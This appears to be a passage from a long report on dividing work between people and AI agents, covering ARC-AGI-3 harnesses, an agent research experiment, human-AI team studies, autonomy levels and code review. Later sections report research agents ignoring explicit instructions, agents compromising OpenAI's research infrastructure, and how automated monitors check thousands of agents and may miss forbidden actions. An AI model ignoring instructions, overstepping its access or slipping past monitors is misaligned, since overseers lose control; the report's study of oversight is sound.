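| Improvising | The more creative half of people outscored every language model on a word test | Contested |
| Storing a great deal and recalling the relevant part | Computers store more, but AI systems lose track of instructions and earlier work | Storage overtaken, recall contested |
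| Reasoning inductively | An AI system needed fewer actions than people on most levels of unfamiliar games | Overtaken in small games, contested in research |
| Exercising judgment | AI systems did the engineering for two research projects but produced papers that experts rejected | Standing, on thin evidence |

### Signals and patterns

People have lost the first advantage, detecting faint light or sound, wherever an engineer can specify the signal. The human eye needs several photons to notice a flash, while laboratory detectors need only one. But people often notice things that nobody told them to look for, such as a colleague's odd silence on the radio. Noticing such things is closer to perceiving a pattern than to detecting a faint light. A designer who wants a machine to detect a pilot's illness has to decide which signs to measure, and illness can show in many ways.

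Computers now recognise some patterns, such as faces, as well as people do, but people have kept more of an advantage where the pattern lies in the relations between things. For instance, if *abc* changes to *abd*, most people would change *ijk* to *ijl*, and they can apply the same rule to a row of unfamiliar symbols.

The psychologist Claire Stevenson and three colleagues compared how children and language models solve analogies. According to the University of Amsterdam (2025), the models mainly recognised patterns in familiar situations and seemed unable to apply the underlying structure when the context changed. This result applies to the models tested, and AI systems have since become much better at finding rules in unfamiliar material.

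### Improvisation and memory

In the Divergent Association Task, a popular measure of creativity, a person or a language model names ten nouns that are as different from each other as possible. *Cat*, *dog* and *hamster* would score badly, while *cat*, *thimble* and *liberty* would score well. A program takes the first seven valid words and estimates the distance between the words in each pair from the contexts in which they appear in a large body of text. Silicon Canals reports on a comparison in which the more creative half of the human participants had a higher average score than any of the models, and the top tenth were even further ahead.

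Whether this is a human advantage depends on which humans are available, a distinction missing from the 1951 list, which compared "people" with "machines" in general. The scores give a company a reason to prefer its most inventive engineer to a language model, but much less reason to prefer an employee picked at random.

The word test is also a weak measure of improvisation. A controller improvises when the usual remedy won't work and the aircraft still have to land, whereas listing unrelated nouns involves no practical problem that the answer could fail to solve. Language models may also have an advantage on the test, because they learn from the same kind of information about words that is used to score it.

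The memory item covers two abilities, storage and recall. A computer can keep every flight plan of the past decade and reproduce any of them exactly, so people no longer have an advantage in storage. Recalling the relevant part at the right moment is harder. *Can LLMs Aid Analogical Reasoning for Strategic Decisions?* distinguishes between retrieving past cases that might resemble a problem and matching the right one to it. A manager who picks the wrong precedent can make a serious mistake, and a larger store contains more precedents that don't fit.

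### Learning the rules of an unfamiliar game

Inductive reasoning is easier to test, because a researcher can invent a rule and see who finds it. The best-known such tests for AI are the ARC-AGI series. Each puzzle in *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) consists of pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must infer the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. Every puzzle is unique, to prevent memorising, and needs only elementary knowledge. The designers wanted puzzles that were easy for people and hard for AI, and planned large-scale tests on people to establish a baseline.

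*The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) reports that 1,455 teams entered the 2025 ARC Prize competition, which limited their computing power, and that the winner scored 24.03 per cent.

The third version replaced the puzzles with small interactive games. The player must explore, work out how the game behaves, infer the goal and plan how to reach it. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains that the score depends on how efficiently the player acts compared with people, so a program that wins by trying everything scores badly. Efficiency matters for the comparison because people are good at learning quickly from little experience. PPC Land describes an MIT comparison in which people in unfamiliar environments soon moved from random actions to purposeful ones, while AI models continued to act more randomly. The researchers thought the models were poor at designing experiments and revising their beliefs.

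In March 2026, *ARC-AGI-3* called its games the only general test of this kind that AI systems had not yet mastered. By September, OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra had nearly mastered them, but its score depended heavily on the *harness*, the software that connects a model to the game and controls what information the model can retain between moves.

With the standard harness, which lets a model carry forward notes it chooses to keep, Astra scored 62.7 per cent for about $26,000, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. A second harness, the "provider adapter", also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next. Astra scored 99.9 per cent with it, for $18,817, according to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. Astra still scored 96.7 per cent using the adapter with reasoning set to none, so memory made more difference than extra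 reasoning.

OpenAI had noticed something similar in July with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) describes settings that kept the model's reasoning and condensed its history when it grew too long. On one game, no leading model had got past the first level with the official harness, but Sol finished all six with OpenAI's harness.

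Many people, including TNW by its own admission, compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with Sol's 7.8 per cent. TNW points out that Sol's score came from the standard harness. Astra scored 62.7 per cent on that harness, which is still a very large improvement.

When a designer is choosing between a person and a machine, Astra's higher score is more relevant, as long as the designer can buy the setup that produced it and that setup works outside the games. The standard harness discards a model's reasoning after every move, a handicap the human players did not have. A designer would also install a whole system, including its memory. The standard harness is still fairer for ranking models from different companies, because they all play under the same conditions.

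Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, says in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* that the model beat the human baseline for efficiency on 96 per cent of levels and in effect reached human parity on the test. This makes it hard to maintain that machines can't reason inductively. The 1951 report, though, illustrated induction with Einstein's theory, and scientific problems differ from these games, which are designed to have a rule that a player can find and which show fairly soon whether a guess was right.

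### Judging a research question

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents problems without those conveniences. An *AI agent* is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps, using tools, with limited human direction. The problems were the central questions of two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Neither was public, so an agent could not look up the answer. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and whether people can control them. The other was how to detect a change in the character of the data reaching a certain type of model.

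For each question, an agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model usage, and rented computers for its experiments. The researchers who wrote the original paper then graded the agent's paper as they would a conference submission.

The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired rented machines that kept crashing and ran hundreds of experiments. The researchers intervened only to fix a fault in the agents' software, extend the deadline by a day and ask for a more readable draft. But the authors gave the papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

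Most of the failures involved judgment. The agents began with hypotheses much like the authors' own, then dropped the ambitious ones after small, weak tests. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both left more than half of their model budget unspent. They also ignored explicit instructions, including the limit on the paper's length. Lapses like these are why recall is a contested item in the table.

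Each agent could send its draft to an automated reviewer, which never recommended acceptance. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims rather than starting again with a better design. The automated reviews contained many of the criticisms the human experts made later, but mixed them with minor complaints, and the agents gave both about the same weight. An experienced researcher reading the same list would probably have known which two or three problems were fatal. This ability is a fairly specific example of what the 1951 report called "nebulous".

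A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software produced nearly all the same failures. But the experiment covered only two research questions, and the graders, who had their own preferred approach, knew that an AI had written the papers. No human researcher attempted the questions under the same conditions. The original authors had worked for months, so the experiment compares agents with a professional standard that a competent person might also have failed to meet in six days. Newer models have appeared since, and Kirgis and colleagues plan to test some of them.

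Judgment is easier to score when it takes the form of a forecast. In a forecasting tournament, people or programs give probabilities for events that have not happened yet, and the organisers score them when the outcomes are known. A common method, the Brier score, is

(*p* − *o*)²

where *p* is the forecast probability and *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower is better, and someone who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25.

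Kirgis and colleagues collected forecasts of this sort from twelve collaborators before sharing the results. The median forecast gave the agents a 30 per cent chance of producing a paper that deserved at least a weak acceptance, which they did not do, for a score of 0.09. It also gave them a 60 per cent chance of producing a finding that would interest the authors, which they did, for a score of 0.16. But nine of the eleven who answered a question about engineering expected the agents to get stuck in errors they could not resolve, and the agents overcame every obstacle except one software fault. These AI researchers had underestimated what the agents could do, which is another reason not to treat a survey of beliefs as a measure of performance.

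Forecasting tests only part of judgment. A controller who correctly estimates the chance of a collision at 1 in 10,000 still has to decide whether that is low enough to let both aircraft continue, and no outcome will show that the chosen threshold was right.

### Average success and reliability

An AI system can do well on average and still be a poor choice for a function that must not fail. METR, which evaluates AI systems, separates average performance from reliability by reporting two *time horizons*. A system's 50 per cent horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Its 80 per cent horizon is the length it completes four times out of five, which is shorter because systems succeed more often on shorter tasks.

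How much an organisation should care about each figure depends on whether it can check the result and try again. If a program succeeds half the time and its failures are independent, at least one of five attempts will succeed about 97 per cent of the time. That may be good enough for software that can be tested after each attempt, but there is no time for five attempts when two aircraft are approaching the same runway. Even an 80 per cent success rate is low when tasks depend on each other, since a job with ten such tasks in sequence would succeed only about 11 per cent of the time.

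When nobody can check the answers, a designer might run the program three times and take the majority answer. This would raise a success rate of 80 per cent to almost 90 if the errors were independent, but it would not help if the program made the same mistake each time. In the experiment by Kirgis and colleagues, a second model from another company largely repeated the failures of the first, so using two suppliers may not make the errors independent either.

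Time horizons are also a limited guide to allocation. METR's tasks come mostly from software work, and the time a task takes a person is only a rough measure of how hard it is for a machine. The agents repaired the rented computers, which might have taken a person hours, but they didn't see that a promising idea deserved a better test, which an experienced researcher might have seen in a few minutes.

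People are unreliable too. A controller who resolves 99 per cent of difficult conflicts would be a better choice than a program that resolves 95 per cent, but the designer has to measure both rates. Assuming that the human rate is perfect makes the machine look worse than it is.

### Do people and AI together beat the better of the two?

When a machine performs a function better on average but a person still notices some of its errors, one would expect the two together to do better than either alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines more than 100 experimental studies to test this. A follow-up, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), does the same for *generative* AI, which produces text, images or code. The two analyses share almost no studies.

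The results are given as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individual results vary. If test scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, a *g* of −0.35 means the combination scored 3.5 points lower on average.

| | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Type of AI | Mostly not generative | Generative |
| Comparisons | 370 | 1,955, from 420 papers |
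| Person with AI, against person alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| Person with AI, against the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |

AI helped people, but people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. The second result for 2026 uses only 171 comparisons, because most experimenters had not tested the AI alone.

The first result is relevant to a hospital deciding whether to buy an AI system for its radiologists, and the second to one deciding whether the system still needs the radiologists.

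The comparison with "the better of the two" is slightly biased against the combination, because the experimenters learn which partner is better only from the results. If the person and the AI are really equal, chance will put one ahead, and the combination will be compared with that higher score. With 50 results for each partner, this would make the combination look worse by about 0.08, so it probably doesn't explain most of the −0.35. Still, a designer who can't tell in advance which partner is better may reasonably prefer the combination to guessing which one to use.

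Kahn (2025), in *The problem with 'human in the loop' AI?*, reported that AI was outperforming some professionals and suggested that the weak point was often the human. A reviewer can be good at catching an AI's errors and still make the results worse. If an AI is right in 90 cases out of 100, and the reviewer corrects five of the ten errors but overrules six of the correct answers, the pair gets only 89 right. The reviewer has to recognise when the AI is wrong, which is the same problem as deciding which cases each should handle.

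The 2024 analysis fits this explanation. Human-AI combinations outperformed the better partner when people alone were better than the AI alone, and did worse than the better partner when the AI was better. They also did worse than the better partner in decision tasks, and significantly better in tasks that involved creating something. A writer can take one good paragraph from a machine's draft and discard the rest, but someone making a yes-or-no decision has to choose between their own judgment and the machine's.

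In the 2026 analysis, people working with AI did much better than people working alone when the AI was the stronger partner, but not when the person was. When the person is stronger, the team has to beat that person's solo performance to beat its better member, so the gain that Vaccaro and colleagues found in 2024 for such teams does not clearly reappear with generative AI. The 2026 analysis also found that AI working alone outperformed people working alone by more in decision tasks than in creative tasks, where the two performed about equally.

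Vaccaro and colleagues found that combinations in which the person and the AI did different parts of the task performed better than other combinations, whether measured against the person alone (p = 0.005) or against the better of the two partners (p = 0.031). This gives some support to the old idea of dividing the work rather than having both partners work on the same function. They treat the result as a hypothesis to test in experiments, because the studies with a division of labour may have differed from the rest in other ways. They also tested several features of the studies, which makes it more likely that one would look significant by chance.

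Results varied greatly between experiments, so the averages are of little use for predicting results in any particular job. The studies measured speed, accuracy and creative quality, which a designer would not treat as interchangeable. The estimates also do not cover long-term changes in people's skills.

The 2026 analysis is itself an example of work divided between humans and machines. AI agents searched for studies, screened 15,495 records, read the promising papers and extracted the numbers. The three researchers checked a sample of 30 papers at each stage and used a second AI system from a different family for larger checks. They warn that different models may make similar errors and that larger independent checks are needed. Their averages agree closely with the earlier ones, which is reassuring, but both analyses could still share an error.

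### Reasons that do not depend on ability

People may also have a claim to a function regardless of how well they perform it. A program might predict from a patient's records whether she will agree to an operation, and be right 97 times in 100. A hospital that operated on the basis of these predictions would nearly always do what its patients wanted, but without their consent. The decision belongs to the patient because it is her body, even if the program can predict her choice better than she can.

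However, consent doesn't require a human to do the work. A patient has the right to decide whether to have an operation, but she can agree to let a robot perform it, and might sensibly prefer that if the robot makes fewer mistakes.

Accountability works similarly. If a patient is harmed, a person should explain what happened, put it right where possible and face the consequences. But the person who answers for a machine need not approve each of its decisions. A manufacturer or hospital director could answer for thousands of operations without attending any, provided they have the power to change how the machine works or stop using it.

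Requiring human approval can also do harm. If an AI system alone misses 10 cancers in every 1,000 scans and the same system with a doctor's approval misses 14, a hospital that requires approval accepts four more missed cancers per 1,000 scans. It might have good reasons to accept some extra misses, but it should tell patients, since they bear the risk.

A hospital that keeps a doctor in the process because she notices things the software misses has to test that claim again whenever the software changes. If it keeps her because patients are entitled to an explanation from somebody, that reason can still hold however much the software improves, but the hospital has to give her the time and records to find out what happened.

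## How is work divided between people and AI agents now?

In the arrangements described so far, a person divides the work or writes the rule for dividing it. An AI agent can do some of the dividing itself. Suppose an airport manager asks an agent to find out why so many arrivals were late last month. She has stated a goal without listing any functions. The agent might decide to collect the flight records, calculate the delays, sort them by cause and draft a report. It might do the calculations itself, give the sorting to a second agent and ask the manager for a password.

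The agent has then listed the functions and assigned them, and it can leave something off the list. If it overlooks interviewing the controllers, nobody will interview them, and the manager may not notice because the report looks complete. A panel following the 1983 nuclear procedure would have had several rounds of testing to find the gap.

People still set the limits. The manager's employer decides which records the agent can open, and the agent's developer decides when it has to stop and ask. Within those limits, the agent can divide the work differently for every request.

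### Five roles for the user

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define an agent's autonomy as the extent to which its developers designed it to operate without the user's involvement. They distinguish five levels by the role left to the user.

| Level | User's role | Who plans the work | What the user can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | User | Direct everything, and call on the agent for help |
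| 2 | Collaborator | Both | Edit the plan, keep some tasks, take over any of the agent's |
| 3 | Consultant | Agent, with the user's advice | Ask for changes or pause the agent, but not take over directly |
| 4 | Approver | Agent | Supply missing passwords and approve important actions |
| 5 | Observer | Agent | Read the log and switch the agent off |

Sheridan and Verplank's levels mostly describe who selects and authorises an action, while these levels describe the user's part in a whole job, including planning which actions to take. At level 2, the airport manager could do the interviews herself, and at level 3 she could tell the agent to add them to its plan. At level 4, the agent would show her the plan without asking for her opinion, so the interviews would be more likely to stay out of it.

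Feng and colleagues argue that developers can choose an agent's level of autonomy separately from its abilities, much as Bradshaw and colleagues had separated self-directedness from self-sufficiency. For example, an agent that can only use a calculator has a lot of autonomy if it runs all day without supervision.

At level 5 on the 1978 scale, the computer needs approval for every action it selects. The newer level 4 agent asks only when it can't continue or when an action is important, so it has to recognise which actions are important and, in effect, decide which decisions belong to the user. The user can list some important actions in advance, but only the ones she thinks of. Feng and colleagues leave this problem open, along with how to stop a bored user from approving everything without reading it.

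They also suggest that an outside body certify the highest level at which an agent may work. Testers would have the agent attempt some tasks alone, then add a little more human help in each round until it succeeded. This fits poorly with the rest of their argument, because an incompetent agent that needs help could receive the same low level as a competent one whose developers built it to ask. The levels are still convenient for describing a design, and *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) uses them to rate the risk of agents that organisations build for their own use.

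### How workers would divide the work

*Future of Work with AI Agents* (Shao, Zope and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,500 workers in 104 occupations between January and May 2025 about how their work should be divided between them and AI agents. The survey covered 844 computer-based tasks from a US Department of Labor database. The researchers also asked 52 AI experts what agents could do at the time.

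For 46.1 per cent of the tasks, workers were on average positive about handing the task over completely. The most common reason, given in 69 per cent of the favourable responses, was to free up time for more valuable work. In arts, design and media, workers were positive about only 17.1 per cent of tasks. The tasks workers most wanted to hand over were not generally the ones experts thought agents could do. The correlation between the two rankings was only 0.17, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

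Shao and colleagues also introduced a *human agency scale*, which grades a task by how much human involvement it needs. At H1 the agent does the task alone. At H3 the person and the agent work as equal partners and do better than either would alone. At H5 the agent can't function without continuous human involvement.

Workers and experts chose the same level for only 26.9 per cent of tasks. Workers chose more human involvement than the experts thought necessary for 47.5 per cent of tasks, and less for about a quarter. H3 was the workers' most common choice in 47 of the 104 occupations, and editors were the only workers who mostly chose H5. The experts thought H1 predominated in 16 occupations, including computer programmers, proofreaders and travel agents.

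Part of the gap is probably a disagreement about facts, on which either side could be wrong, and not a wish among workers to keep tasks that machines could do. The survey measured the "desired" level by asking how much collaboration would be *needed* to complete the task effectively, so a worker who chose H4 may have been judging the machine's ability. Among those who spoke negatively about using AI, the main concern was also lack of trust in its accuracy or reliability. The definition of H3 is a further source of confusion because it assumes that a person and a machine together outperform either one alone, and Vaccaro and colleagues found that on average they don't.

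The experts did not agree closely with each other either. Their ratings had a Krippendorff's alpha of about 0.5, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Agents have improved a great deal since early 2025, so the experts' ratings are now out of date. The tasks also came from existing job descriptions, which leave out new work such as supervising agents.

Shao and colleagues looked at whether investment followed the workers' preferences. They matched start-ups backed by the investment firm Y Combinator to the tasks, and 41 per cent of the matches involved tasks that workers had little desire to automate. However, the number of start-ups per task did not differ significantly between the tasks workers wanted to hand over and those they wanted to keep. This suggests the companies were ignoring workers' preferences rather than working against them.

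### Who leads the research at an AI company?

AI companies have early access to the newest agents and employ people who know how to use them. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* described how the company was delegating a growing share of AI development to AI systems. In September 2026, Anthropic published a prototype index of that share.

The index uses a scale from Epoch AI, a research organisation that has also listed more than sixty AI research tasks and rated how far current systems automate each one. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the scale runs from AL0, where AI has no part in the work, to AL5, where humans have none. At AL3, Anthropic's model Claude can do large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, Claude "leads", meaning it can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises.

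Claude led 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. More than 90 per cent of the work in August was at AL3 or above, and none of the areas Anthropic measured had reached AL5. Work under close human direction (AL3) was therefore still the largest category, at between 64 and 74 per cent.

Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings from internal records, including messages on Slack, the workplace chat service. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledged the risk of having AI evaluate AI-generated work and the lack of a standard method. Written records also tend to miss thinking. A researcher may spend a morning deciding that an experiment is worth running and then type one line asking Claude to run it. Price and Pulliam had found the same weakness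 in methods for studying reactor operators, whose hardest work was invisible. A rater that always overcredited Claude would inflate both figures, but would be unlikely to produce a rise from under 1 to 26 per cent unless the rater or the records had also changed.

Campbell (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, reports a proposal that third parties validate such figures. An earlier review shows why that would help. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report on AI research and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR thought that a survey of how people used the models provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of its sample size and question framing. METR completed this review before the September index came out, so it did not assess whether the 26 per cent figure is right.

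OpenAI had published its own measurements eleven days earlier, in *Research acceleration* (2026). In it, the company announced that it now had an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. Until June, the agents had run for less total time than the humans had worked.

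eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* interprets the 3.1 as the amount of work that OpenAI hands to agents, not the number of researchers they could replace. That seems right, because the figure counts running time. Three agents that spend a day failing at the same problem count for as much as three that solve different ones.

People at OpenAI still set the research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. Very little of the agents' output was high-level planning. Over the previous six months, people had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. OpenAI also used an AI system to judge which tasks had succeeded, so both companies' figures depend partly on AI ratings of AI work.

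The two reports are compatible, since Claude can lead a task even if a person intervenes once. Anthropic measured how much of the work the AI does, while OpenAI reported how often it needs help. An employer planning how many agents one person can supervise would also need to know how long each intervention takes. Suppose a researcher runs four agents on six-hour tasks, and each needs help once. If helping takes 15 minutes, he spends one hour of the six on it. If it takes 90 minutes, he spends all six, and when two agents need him at once, one has to wait.

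OpenAI expects the tasks hardest to automate to take up a growing share of researchers' effort. This is leftover allocation again, although the tasks left to people include choosing what to research, which many researchers would probably want to keep. The agents are also changing how people work with each other. Several OpenAI teams used to hold office hours for colleagues who had trouble with their experiments. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding them. This saves time, but junior researchers may have learned from those sessions, as assistants in the control centres of 1950 learned by watching the controllers.

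### Who reviews the code?

The more code agents write, the more there is to check. Human review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. The company described this as an example of Amdahl's law: speeding up one part of a process exposes the next slowest part. For example, if writing and reviewing each take half the time, and an agent makes the writing ten times faster, the whole job still takes 55 per cent as long as before.

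*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) is a study of this problem at a mid-sized software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a one-year goal of using AI to double the number of pull requests each engineer completed. A *pull request* is a proposed change to a program, which colleagues can review before it becomes part of the shared code.

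He and colleagues had records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Developers started using AI at different times, so the researchers could compare how much each one's output changed after starting with the change among coworkers whose use of AI stayed the same in those months. This removes the effects of lasting differences between developers and of events that affected everyone equally.

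| Measure | Earlier | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Pull requests that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests on which a human reviewer commented | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests that an automated system reviewed | 19% | 84% |

Output per developer had slightly more than doubled, but AI may not have caused all of the increase. The size of AI's effect is less certain than its direction. He et al.'s main estimate is that AI multiplied a developer's output by 1.46 at the level of use reached in April 2026. Two other methods gave average gains from adopting AI of only about 14 and 18 per cent, neither significant at the 5 per cent level. They argue that these methods underestimate the gain because it grows as developers use the tools more.

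The total number of pull requests grew by a factor of 3.1, while the number of people reviewing them grew by a factor of only 1.5, so the number of pull requests per reviewer roughly doubled. For every 100 pull requests in the earlier period, there were about 310 in the later one. Using the table, we estimate that the number on which a human reviewer commented rose from 39 to about 65, while the number that no person reviewed rose ninefold, from 11 to about 99.

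The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but approved about twice as many without comment. A reviewer who approves without comment may have read the code and found nothing wrong. But a reviewer with twice the load has less time to read each change, and the records don't show how closely anyone looked.

Quality did not obviously suffer. Developers did not undo a larger share of changes, and they were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but note that their measures miss many defects and any gradual decline in how easy the code is to maintain. The company may have lost little by relying on the automated reviewers if they were good enough, but the study did not test how many faults they caught.

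The company was also unusually well suited to AI because it didn't limit spending on the tools and had many new code repositories. In repositories from before 2022, the gain was small and not statistically significant. He and his colleagues therefore treat their estimates as an upper bound for the industry. Developers chose when to start using AI, and some may have changed their working habits in the same month.

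The company had a target for writing code, but the study describes no matching target for reviewing it. Such a target also influences who or what does the work that follows, even if it doesn't mention that work. Here, most of the review went to software because software had the capacity to take it on. Checking Feigh and Pritchett's second requirement, that each person must be able to do all of their functions together, would have revealed the problem in advance.

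Other studies have similar findings, with some differences. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) summarises a study by Duma and colleagues, who found that many AI-generated pull requests received no review. When people were involved, they often steered the agent instead of independently checking its code. Zhong and colleagues examined 278,790 review conversations and found that people went through 11.8 per cent more rounds of review for AI-generated code than for human-written code. A third study, by He and colleagues, found no increase in rounds, but AI-written changes received about 9 per cent more human comments and took about 20 per cent longer from first human review to completion.

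### Who watches thousands of agents?

Agents need supervision while they work, as well as review of their finished code, because they can do damage along the way. According to Mint, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August. That is too many for staff to watch, so an automatic monitor checks each action before the agent carries it out. The monitor analysed more than a billion decisions that month and blocked more than 21,000, or one in 47,000.

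A second system reviews transcripts of the agents' work afterwards. It flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of the most serious cases go to people. Business Today reports that the system flags one or two in every 1,000 transcripts. If the two figures cover the same transcripts, at most about one in a million goes to a person.

Anthropic has largely given the monitoring to machines, the solution that Viteles mentioned in 1951, but these machines now monitor other machines. A low rate of blocking could mean that the agents rarely attempt forbidden actions or that the monitor misses many of them. To find out which, the company would have to plant forbidden actions and count how many get through, and also check how many blocked actions were harmless. These checks would measure the two error rates in Sheridan and Parasuraman's calculation.

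In July 2026 OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It shut down a service it used for training, then restored it with significant additional restrictions. The incident also involved Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Afterward, OpenAI paused one kind of training for two weeks on its latest models intended for release.

Older automation could also do harm by carrying out its assigned function badly, as at Strasbourg, where the aircraft followed the wrong descent command. An agent with general-purpose tools can also do things outside its assigned functions. An autopilot cannot open the airline's payroll because nobody connected the two, but an agent that can write and run programs may find a way into such a system that its designer never considered. Listing an agent's functions therefore doesn't limit it to them, and the designer has to decide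 what it can access as well as what it should do.

Feng and colleagues' levels cover only part of that decision. Their paper distinguishes autonomy from *agency*, an agent's capacity to act, which depends on its tools. A developer can reduce an agent's agency by removing a tool, or reduce its autonomy by making it ask before using the tool. Removing the tool still works when the person who approves its use is asleep or overloaded, but it also prevents legitimate use.

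Restrictions can also move work instead of stopping it. In August OpenAI required its Astra model to run in a more secure environment. In the training work OpenAI analysed, the computing power devoted to models of that class fell by 59.2 per cent during the following week, but other models made up about 85 per cent of that drop. Anyone who restricts one agent has to consider which other person or machine will get its work.

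Agents also complicate the rule that a user must approve important actions, because the user may be another agent. Feng and colleagues define the user as whoever makes the initial request. In the airport example, the second agent's user is the first agent, which could approve an action without the manager knowing. If her employer wants a person to make certain decisions, its rules have to require a person's approval, and the first agent has to pass those requests on to her.
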